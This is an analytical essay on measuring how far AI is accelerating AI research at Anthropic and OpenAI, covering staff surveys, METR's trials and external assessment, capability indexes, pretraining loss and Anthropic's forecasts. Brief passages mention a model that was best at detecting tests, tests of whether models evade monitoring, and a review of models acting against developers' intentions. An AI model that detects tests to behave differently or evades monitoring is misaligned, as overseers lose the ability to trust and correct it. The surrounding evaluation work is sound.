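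The index covers more than programming, so it is a better guide to research than the share of code. But a scale with steps can exaggerate a change. If Claude could do 45 per cent of every task from a general instruction in February and 55 per cent in August, its contribution would have grown by ten percentage points, but the index would rise from 0 to 100 per cent because "leads" requires most of the task. Real tasks vary, so the effect is weaker in practice, but some of the rise from 1 to 26 per cent may come from work that was already close to the threshold.

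Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the index "the clearest indication yet" that AI can speed up the development of future models. However, the index measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. A team could let Claude lead everything and still move more slowly if its people spent their days checking the results. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that Anthropic pointed to the lack of standard methods and the risks of having AI evaluate AI-produced work.

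OpenAI asked its researchers who had thought of the main ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, the specialists in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out about two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that the main idea was his own but had started to work well only after Codex suggested a change, Infobae reported. Researchers in later stages of training still credited people with all the ideas. People don't remember very reliably who thought of what, but these interviews cover the choice of ideas, which token counts and success rates barely measure.

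### Why staff estimates mislead

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much on projects they would have worked on anyway as they would have without any AI. Anthropic found a large gain plausible but expected the true gain to be "somewhat lower", partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

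A claim that AI made employees "4x" more productive is ambiguous. Ryan Greenblatt listed several things "4x" could mean in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

- The company would be equally happy if it had no AI but all its employees did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt calls this serial labour acceleration.
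- The company would be equally happy if it had no AI but four times as many similar employees. This is a weaker claim, because four people can't do a month's work in a week if each step depends on the one before.
- Last week's work would have taken four weeks without AI. This is weaker still, since without AI people would have chosen different work.
- AI does three quarters of the work. This may imply very little about speed.

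These meanings can give very different results. For example, a researcher might ask an agent for forty charts and look at all of them. Drawing them by hand would have taken her a week, so by the third meaning she is several times more productive. But without AI, she would have drawn only the two charts she needed and finished in a morning.

Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that Mythos made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast in the serial sense. If he believed the figure was 4, he would expect AI to be able to take over coding in about 1.3 years instead of four years. An ambiguity in one survey question could therefore move a well-informed outsider's forecast by nearly three years. He complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the survey, even though outsiders couldn't test the model themselves. Anthropic later referred readers to a section on the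 survey's methods in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.7.

People misjudge their own speed even when the question is clear. METR showed this in a randomised trial in the first half of 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush, Barnes and Rein). Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. They had actually taken 19 per cent longer with AI.

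The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown itself is less relevant now than the programmers' misperception of it. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when it had made them about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers made the same error, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. There is no particular reason to expect exactly the same error from different people using different tools, but it is useful to know that the programmers erred by overestimating.

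METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers returning from the first trial seemed to be 18 per cent faster with AI and new recruits 4 per cent faster, though both estimates were also consistent with no effect. The experiment had also stopped working properly. Some programmers refused to take part if it meant doing half their tasks without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. AI presumably helped most on those tasks, so METR thought the true gain was probably larger and began redesigning the study. Good control groups are getting harder to find, which will leave AI developers and outsiders more dependent on surveys.

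In May 2026, METR criticised an Anthropic survey that predated the March poll. Anthropic had used the survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, but it agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The review doesn't cover Mythos Preview, and the March poll had 130 respondents, so the same criticisms don't automatically apply to the fourfold estimate. But METR also noted that well-calibrated answers are hard to get, which is true of any survey of this kind.

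In its November report, OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep the most advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. A team willing to lose 40 per cent of its members must think that the remaining 60 per cent could do at least as much with agents as the whole team could without them. That implies a gain of 1/0.6, or about 1.7 times, in Greenblatt's weaker sense of having more employees. A fourfold gain would have justified giving up 75 per cent.

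The 101 respondents to the headcount question worked at OpenAI, not Anthropic, and were judging a later model. People may also be reluctant to give up colleagues, even hypothetically. Still, the value OpenAI's staff placed on their agents was much closer to Greenblatt's guess than to the result of Anthropic's survey.

### From faster work to faster progress

Even a correct estimate of how much faster people work on some tasks would overstate how much faster research moves. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, explains why. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes

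1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Take a project that lasts ten days, of which six go on coding and running experiments and four on deciding what to do and reviewing the results. If agents make the first kind of work four times faster, the six days shrink to one and a half, and the project takes five and a half days. It is 1/(0.4 + 0.6/4), or about 1.8, times faster. If the agents became infinitely fast, the project would still take four days, so the speed-up could never exceed 2.5.

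This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became a bottleneck as Claude produced more code, and staff had many more ideas for projects than the company could pursue. A company can automate the bottleneck too, and Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed code change before it is merged. In the example, if agents also did two of the remaining four days' work four times faster, the project would take four days, a speed-up of 2.5. The share of work that agents can't accelerate therefore matters more than how quickly they do the rest.

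Limited computing power can reduce the gain further. AI researchers test most ideas by training models, and if their chips are already busy around the clock, proposing experiments faster only makes the queue longer. Researchers can still gain by choosing better experiments or using less computing power for each one, but overall progress speeds up less than their own work does. The agents also need chips, some of which could otherwise have run experiments.

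Greenblatt put rough numbers on this. He assumed that the rate of progress in AI methods is proportional to *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *L* is how fast people work and *C* is the computing power available for experiments. If *L* rises to 4 and *C* stays at 1, methods improve about 2.15 times as fast. He also assumed that better methods account for two thirds of AI progress, and that the other third comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. Overall progress is then 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast. If *L* is instead 1.8, as in the example above, overall progress is about 1.25 times as fast.

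Greenblatt was unsure of the exponents. If the exponent on labour is 0.3, four times faster work makes progress 1.3 times faster. If it is 0.7, progress is 2.1 times faster. The difference matters because Anthropic treats a doubling of the overall rate of progress as a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company estimated that reaching it would take roughly ten times its current uplift. Greenblatt thought that about 5.3 times faster work would be enough, so if the staff's fourfold estimate were right, Anthropic would already have been close to the threshold.

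OpenAI makes the same qualification in general terms, saying that overall progress probably won't keep up with its figures on agent use, code and experiments. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

### Measuring the models themselves

One way to avoid these problems is to measure how quickly the models improve, regardless of how the work gets done. OpenAI's internal capability index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, while Epoch AI had measured a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* pointed out that the two indexes use different benchmarks, so the gap between them may mean little. This measure also lags, because research that agents sped up in October would mostly affect models released later.

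In November 2026 OpenAI's Pachocki proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses back to GPT-3.5 and suggested that developers agree on limits that none would cross until they could monitor their models well enough.

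Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own losses and praised the measure as a research tool, partly because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he identified three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Loss does not capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for doing them well. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported Kaplan's figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable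 o3.

Developers could also make their loss look worse than it is to stay under a limit, and doing so would barely hurt their business. Customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss, and a developer can raise it without harming the finished product, for example by changing the end of the training schedule. To make a capability index look worse, the company would have to sell a worse model or lie about it.

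Kaplan's remaining worry was that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. In Anthropic's automated tests, four recent models that went through the later stages of training together misbehaved less the larger they were. He called this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the best at detecting tests.

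Loss is not easy to compare between companies either. Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761, but that doesn't make Claude three times better, because the result depends on which text the developer uses and how it divides the text into tokens. OpenAI's figures come from its own code, and it admits that it had little of the unseen text that such a test requires. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve might be an artefact of the measurement. METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026 without a similar acceleration in capability scores, so someone who looked only at loss would have concluded that progress had sped up sharply.

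Kaplan also undermined a measure that many outsiders rely on, the amount of computation used to train a model. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable in the world at the time, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the threshold California and New York use to decide which models their AI safety laws cover. Outside estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes recent progress more to better methods than to larger training runs, though he still considers computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since developers need it for experiments and for producing training data.

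He proposes combining several measures instead. Developers would keep using pretraining loss as an early warning and add capability scores for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is accelerating research and how much of that research people still do. Embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside the company, would test unreleased models. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on its index, compared with 179.4 for its best released model. The public knows this only because Kaplan chose to publish it.

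## An outside check on Anthropic's rate of progress

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much AI had contributed. Anthropic had promised to take serious precautions by the time AI doubled its rate of progress. Anthropic said publicly in the week METR started that AI had not yet doubled its rate of progress.

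### The threshold and the August risk report

The promise is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what its models can do. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the threshold for automated research as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's work enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have security that could stop the world's best-resourced hackers, and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. Theft matters more then because a thief could use the model to speed up their own research. Faster progress also leaves less time to check each model before it helps build the next one.

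"Two years of progress in one" could mean twice as much progress as in an earlier year, or twice as much as Anthropic would make today without AI. If Anthropic doubled its progress by hiring many good researchers, with no help from AI, it would cross the threshold only in the first sense.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers February to July. The company had updated its threshold for automated research since the previous report, so the two reports' conclusions are hard to compare. It still rated the risk from automated research as "low", though with noticeably less conviction, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Models scored so close to the maximum on its best task-based tests that the tests could no longer distinguish between them. On the threshold, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic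 wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed.

METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less sure. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in that version was just below two, and it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, using figures in the private version. 80,000 Hours gives the same number without mentioning that it came from a single indicator, which can be misleading even if the calculation is correct.

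At 1.97 times the old rate, a company makes 23.6 months of progress in a year, about eleven days short of two years' worth. "Less than a factor of 2" is therefore accurate, but no one can measure AI progress that precisely. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3 and was as likely to be too low as too high, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 would be about 46 per cent. Anthropic thought its estimate was on the high side, which makes the chance smaller. Still, someone who had read only the public sentence would probably have guessed a figure well below 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

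In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

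The public would not have known about the difference between the two versions if Anthropic hadn't shown METR the private one. Anthropic invited the review. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. The staff held about fifteen interviews on a wide range of topics, which METR and Anthropic had agreed on in advance and which excluded the most sensitive ones.

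Anthropic gave METR most of the data it asked for. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of what it saw:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers;
- the history of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, and how much computing power went into each kind of training;
- staff numbers, and which people Anthropic credited with which advances;
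- internal surveys, counts of code changes, and spending on AI agents;
- Anthropic's own analyses and documents about research that AI had done autonomously.

In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the scores Anthropic had recorded for them. But two Anthropic researchers, who METR believed knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration, spent a lot of time collecting data for METR and discussing it. Their help made the data easier to interpret than it would have been from spreadsheets alone.

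As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague with no such conflict review that person's work. This is a fairly good way to handle a tie that evaluators can hardly avoid.

Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. Anthropic and METR agree that METR was free to reach its own conclusions, but the dropped check shows that Anthropic still had some control over which questions METR could answer.

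### How benchmark scores become a growth rate

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from a capability index. No single benchmark can track AI over several years, because a test hard for a 2023 model is trivial for a 2026 model, and the older model would have scored near zero on a test that is hard today. Epoch AI developed the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one long scale.

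In its basic form, the index gives each AI model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, on the same scale. The score it predicts for a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should get half the answers right. If *D* is 150 and *a* is 0.1, a model with a capability of 160 should score 73 per cent and one with a capability of 180 should score 95 per cent.

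Nobody can observe *C*, *D* or *a* directly, so a computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Models tested on both old and new benchmarks link the two ends of the scale, much as two chess players who never met can be compared through opponents they have in common. The size of a point is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes it by assigning scores to two reference models.

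The formula also shows why saturated benchmarks are a problem. In the example, raising a model's score from 50 to 51 per cent adds 0.4 points to its index, whereas raising it from 95 to 96 per cent adds 2.3. Near the top of a benchmark, a few mislabelled answers can therefore move a model's position by weeks of apparent progress. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that Epoch AI has since changed its method to give better-justified estimates of uncertainty. A Bayesian model produces a range of plausible scores for each AI model, and the range should widen when the benchmarks provide little information about that model.

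Anthropic's version, AECI, includes the company's internal models, which Epoch AI cannot test. To estimate a growth rate, METR plotted each model's score against the date the model became available to most Anthropic employees, so that released and unreleased models could go on the same timeline. It then compared the slope of the trend before October 2025 with the slope afterwards.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts the result of this comparison at 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In dprkay's redrawn version of METR's chart (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026), the later trend rises by about 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year, so Anthropic's models gained in one year what had previously taken nearly two.

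The estimate is a ratio, so it depends as much on the earlier period as on the recent one. If 15 points a year was unusually slow for Anthropic and 18 were a fairer baseline, the same recent progress would be an acceleration of only 1.6 times. METR lists an unusually slow start among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

### How firm the doubling is

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale, which matter a lot. According to Brinsa, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. 80,000 Hours reports that almost every version came out at around two. Both reports can be true if most of the estimates are near two and a few are far from it, but a reader can't rule out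 a small acceleration without ruling out those few.

An assumption about tasks can nearly eliminate the acceleration because a point of capability isn't the same size everywhere on the scale. The formula assumes a particular S-shaped curve, which determines how many points a model gains by going from 90 to 95 per cent. Under a different curve, the same improvement might be worth half as many points, and a trend that bends upwards on one scale could be almost straight on the other.

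When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its apparent acceleration is catching up. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make Anthropic's models look worse by comparison than they are. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check this part of METR's analysis with public data. 80,000 Hours reports that he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced by what he found.

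The philosopher Toby Ord used a different method and also found that Anthropic's trend had become only about 1.4 times as steep. He allowed for a one-off jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos models, because they came from a much larger training run than earlier models and larger runs usually bring such jumps. For example, if a company's models gain 15 points every year and a bigger model adds another 10 points once, the index rises by 25 points that year and progress seems to be 1.7 times as fast as usual. The next year, the gain returns to 15 points.

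METR's access to unreleased models is most useful here. Anthropic finished training the models METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4 between July and October, The Indian Express reported. From the public models alone, one could reasonably infer a jump at Mythos and little change in the trend. The newer models stayed on the steeper trend line, which makes a lasting change more likely. They also raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure thezvi found in the documentation for an earlier Claude Haiku model, to 1.9. dprkay thought the data ruled out a jump alone but were consistent with a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before.

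In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled but doubts that AI assistance was responsible. OpenAI's rate of progress on the ordinary ECI had also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody attributed that to coding agents, which were then too weak to help much. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. If reasoning and AI assistance had each doubled the industry's rate of progress, its leading models should now be improving four times as fast as they originally were, but they aren't. Anthropic may therefore have sped up because it got the benefits of reasoning training, a year after OpenAI did.

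Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this argument. In April, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and tested which best predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. That makes the earlier doubling hard to dismiss, though it doesn't establish that the later one had the same cause. Anthropic's new trend should stay straight if the company was only catching up, but get steeper if AI is speeding up AI research. A year or so of further scores may be enough to tell which is happening.

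METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also reflects doubts that the calculation leaves out. Some disagreement remained within the team.

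Even a well-established doubling would apply only to tasks whose answers can be checked. METR doesn't know how far it carries over to work with unclear goals. The index can also miss progress. METR pointed out that scores on mathematics benchmarks had not begun rising much faster, even though AI systems had recently begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been stuck on for decades.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

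METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. It called this figure substantially uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

The 80 per cent is AI's share of the *increase* in speed. If Anthropic progresses at twice its old rate, the increase equals the old rate, and AI supplies 0.8 of it. Without AI, the company would still progress at 1.2 times its old rate, so AI makes it 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would be otherwise. On this calculation, Anthropic had reached two years of progress in one by October compared with its past, but not compared with itself without AI. If the true rate is three times the old one, AI makes the company about 2.1 times as fast, and it crosses the threshold on both comparisons. So people who accept METR's best guesses could still disagree about whether Anthropic had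 crossed the threshold, depending on which comparison they use.

METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. That rules out the most obvious alternative, though a single jump from a larger model could still explain the acceleration. METR also had evidence that pointed to AI as the cause. The trend changed around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Researchers said they were trying many more ideas than before, and one said that some experiments used to go untried because setting one up took a day or two. Staff also thought that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

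Others at Anthropic pointed to different causes. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation that competes with METR's, but it is redacted and identified in the public version only as a factor other than AI. Readers therefore can't tell what it was or how METR answered it.

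The timing is also puzzling. If other causes started the acceleration in 2025 and AI accounted for most of it a year later, AI's contribution must have grown as theirs shrank, while the total stayed close to a straight line. This is possible, since hiring or a research breakthrough may give a temporary boost, and AI was improving throughout. But the public chart would look the same if the original causes had continued, so METR's estimate must be based on something other than the chart.

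METR found that AI was helping researchers rather than replacing them. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff saw early signs that it might soon. METR saw no bottleneck in computing power, data or ideas that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

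### What readers can check

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that wasn't already public. METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It told readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

| Step in METR's argument | What an outsider can check | What an outsider has to take on trust |
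|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's released models improved faster after late 2025 | Public scores and the ordinary ECI | Results on Anthropic's internal benchmarks |
| Unreleased models continued the trend | The points on METR's chart | The scores behind them, which Anthropic produced |
| The trend became about 1.9 times as steep | Anyone can draw new lines through the chart | Very little, given the scores |
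| Growth in training compute wasn't the cause | Rough outside estimates of compute | Anthropic's training records |
| AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration | Interview quotations, surveys and timing | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| No bottleneck is in sight | METR's general conclusion | The details of bottlenecks and Anthropic's forecasts |

For the most part, outsiders can check whether Anthropic sped up, but not why it did or whether the speedup will continue. Those last two questions matter more for a forecast. In reply to Ord's criticism, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris said that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. If he is right, critics can refute the public argument without addressing METR's main reason. METR has reported that the redacted evidence made it take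 the doubling more seriously, but that is of little use to anyone who doesn't trust METR.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the missing details could help other developers go faster. In the statement ETV Bharat carried, McCandlish added that this would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called the decision a trade-off, and said that he thought Anthropic had made the right choice and that the company was still weighing it up.

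The argument is plausible, because a list of the techniques that had doubled a leading company's progress would be valuable to every competitor. But that also makes the redactions commercially useful to Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell which passages it removed for safety and which it would have removed anyway. It also isn't clear that an estimate of overall algorithmic progress would help a rival much without an account of the methods. One solution is to show the full report to someone who has no use for the secrets. thezvi suggested that the US Congress should ask to see it and subpoena Anthropic.

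METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together, in a passage republished in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. It added that the public can't assess that evidence, compare it with evidence from elsewhere or draw its own conclusions, and has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. This is worse than having to trust METR to copy down a number correctly, because a different team of honest evaluators might have interpreted the evidence differently, and nobody outside can find out.

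METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It still criticised the redactions in the opening lines of its report, but a smaller or less established group might have softened its criticism.

Readers can't tell from the contractual terms alone how much a developer will remove. In October, METR had published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report's section on the danger that models might act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic could have vetoed publication entirely, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. However, the October reviewers had worked only from the internal version of the report, without the wider access METR had for its November assessment. Wider access gives evaluators better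 evidence, but it also shows them more that a company will want to keep secret.

### The statement in the securities filing

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, read it alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company appeared to have crossed its threshold already. On 10 November, five days after METR published the assessment, Anthropic agreed that it had met the threshold, in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing. It gave different grounds, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than ... what we have observed from current models".

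The policy allows this, because the threshold applies whether Anthropic observes such an acceleration or expects one. Acting on an expectation makes sense for an early warning, since security takes time to build and a company that waited for proof would start too late. Relying on an expectation also means that Anthropic didn't have to withdraw what it had written in August. But the statement is partly a forecast, and it gives outsiders no probability, date or index score to judge it by. Anthropic could have published the scores it expected from its next models, so that readers could check later whether it was right. METR had seen forecasts of this kind, and Anthropic had redacted the details.

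80,000 Hours noted that the company said in the filing that it was evaluating the implications, but didn't explain what it would do. It's therefore unclear whether the company's security and monitoring already meet the standard it had set for this point. METR's assessment can't resolve this because it was about the rate of progress.

It's hard to know whether METR's work prompted the announcement. The timing is suggestive, but on the day METR published, McCandlish had already promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy. A company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose a commitment that might become expensive. METR's work clearly changed how much an outsider could infer from Anthropic's own statements. In August, the public had a sentence placing the company below the threshold. By 5 November, the public knew that the private version was much less certain,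 that several unreleased models had continued the faster trend, and that evaluators who took no payment thought a doubling was the best guess. Anthropic's later announcement was easier to believe because it agreed with an assessment the company hadn't written.

METR could not have done this from outside. On 20 November, it published separate results from its tests of publicly available models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported fast improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research, but also that those abilities were getting harder to measure.

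## How accurate developers and outsiders have been

On 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) urged the White House to prepare for "powerful AI", which it thought "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On its website, Anthropic put the forecast more strongly: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It credited this expectation to an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt pointed out that Amodei had written only that such AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer.

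Amodei gave yet another version the same month at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said he was 70 or 80 per cent confident that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields were two, three or maybe four years away. Willison records that Clark told Politico powerful AI "will be built" in late 2026 or early 2027.

The grade depends on the version of the forecast. A forecast that something *could* happen is almost impossible to get wrong, and Amodei's range runs until March 2029. As of December 2026, the website's version and Clark's still have a few months left. But Anthropic listed four properties that powerful AI would have, and these allow a provisional grade.

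The most demanding is intellectual ability that matches or exceeds that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. AI comes closest in mathematics, where it has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been stuck on for decades. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. METR found that Anthropic's models could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of model training, even though the company has strong reasons to make them good at it. In May 2026, Clark predicted that people and AI together would make a Nobel-level breakthrough within a year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026). He presumably thought they hadn't made one yet. AI may have reached this standard in mathematics, but nobody has shown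 that it has in "most disciplines".

Anthropic also expected powerful AI to use every interface available to a person working at a computer. On OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, the best score rose from 24.5 per cent to 72.6 per cent during 2025. Anthropic didn't say how reliable the system had to be, so this expectation has largely been met.

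Powerful AI should also work through complex tasks on its own for "hours, days, or even weeks". That could mean the AI's running time or the time a person would need. If it means the time a person would need, AI can do tasks that take hours and probably some that take days. Anthropic reports that METR rated Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what METR could measure. In another experiment, Claude agents worked for a total of 800 hours on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, whereas two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. No one has yet shown that AI can complete, unaided, tasks that would take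 a person weeks.

The remaining property is the ability to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections. Read literally, this is easy to satisfy, because a model that writes code can send commands to any instrument with a software interface. Running a laboratory well is much harder, and Anthropic gave no test for it.

Greenblatt set a stricter and clearer standard. He defined powerful AI as AI that could do virtually all AI research without people, at least as fast as people do it now. It would also have to be able to do nearly all the remote scientific work of a typical company or laboratory, and most white-collar jobs that people can do from home. He based this high standard on Amodei's essay, which describes millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He would count the forecast as clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any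 of these things by the start of July 2027. In November 2025, he put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 per cent.

His main argument was that Anthropic's date required progress much faster than the existing trend. Working backwards from March 2027, he estimated that by September 2026 engineers would have to be about five times as fast, and AI would have to complete most engineering tasks that take a person many months. By December, AI would have to automate research engineering entirely. Public evidence suggests that neither has happened. In October, OpenAI's agents were completing fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, and METR found that AI at Anthropic was helping researchers rather than replacing them.

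Anthropic's forecast will therefore probably fail by Greenblatt's standard. He assumed the company meant a probability of about 50 per cent, in which case a single miss would prove little. He also wished the company had published forecasts for the months in between, which would have shown much sooner whether the main forecast was on track.

### Ninety per cent of the code

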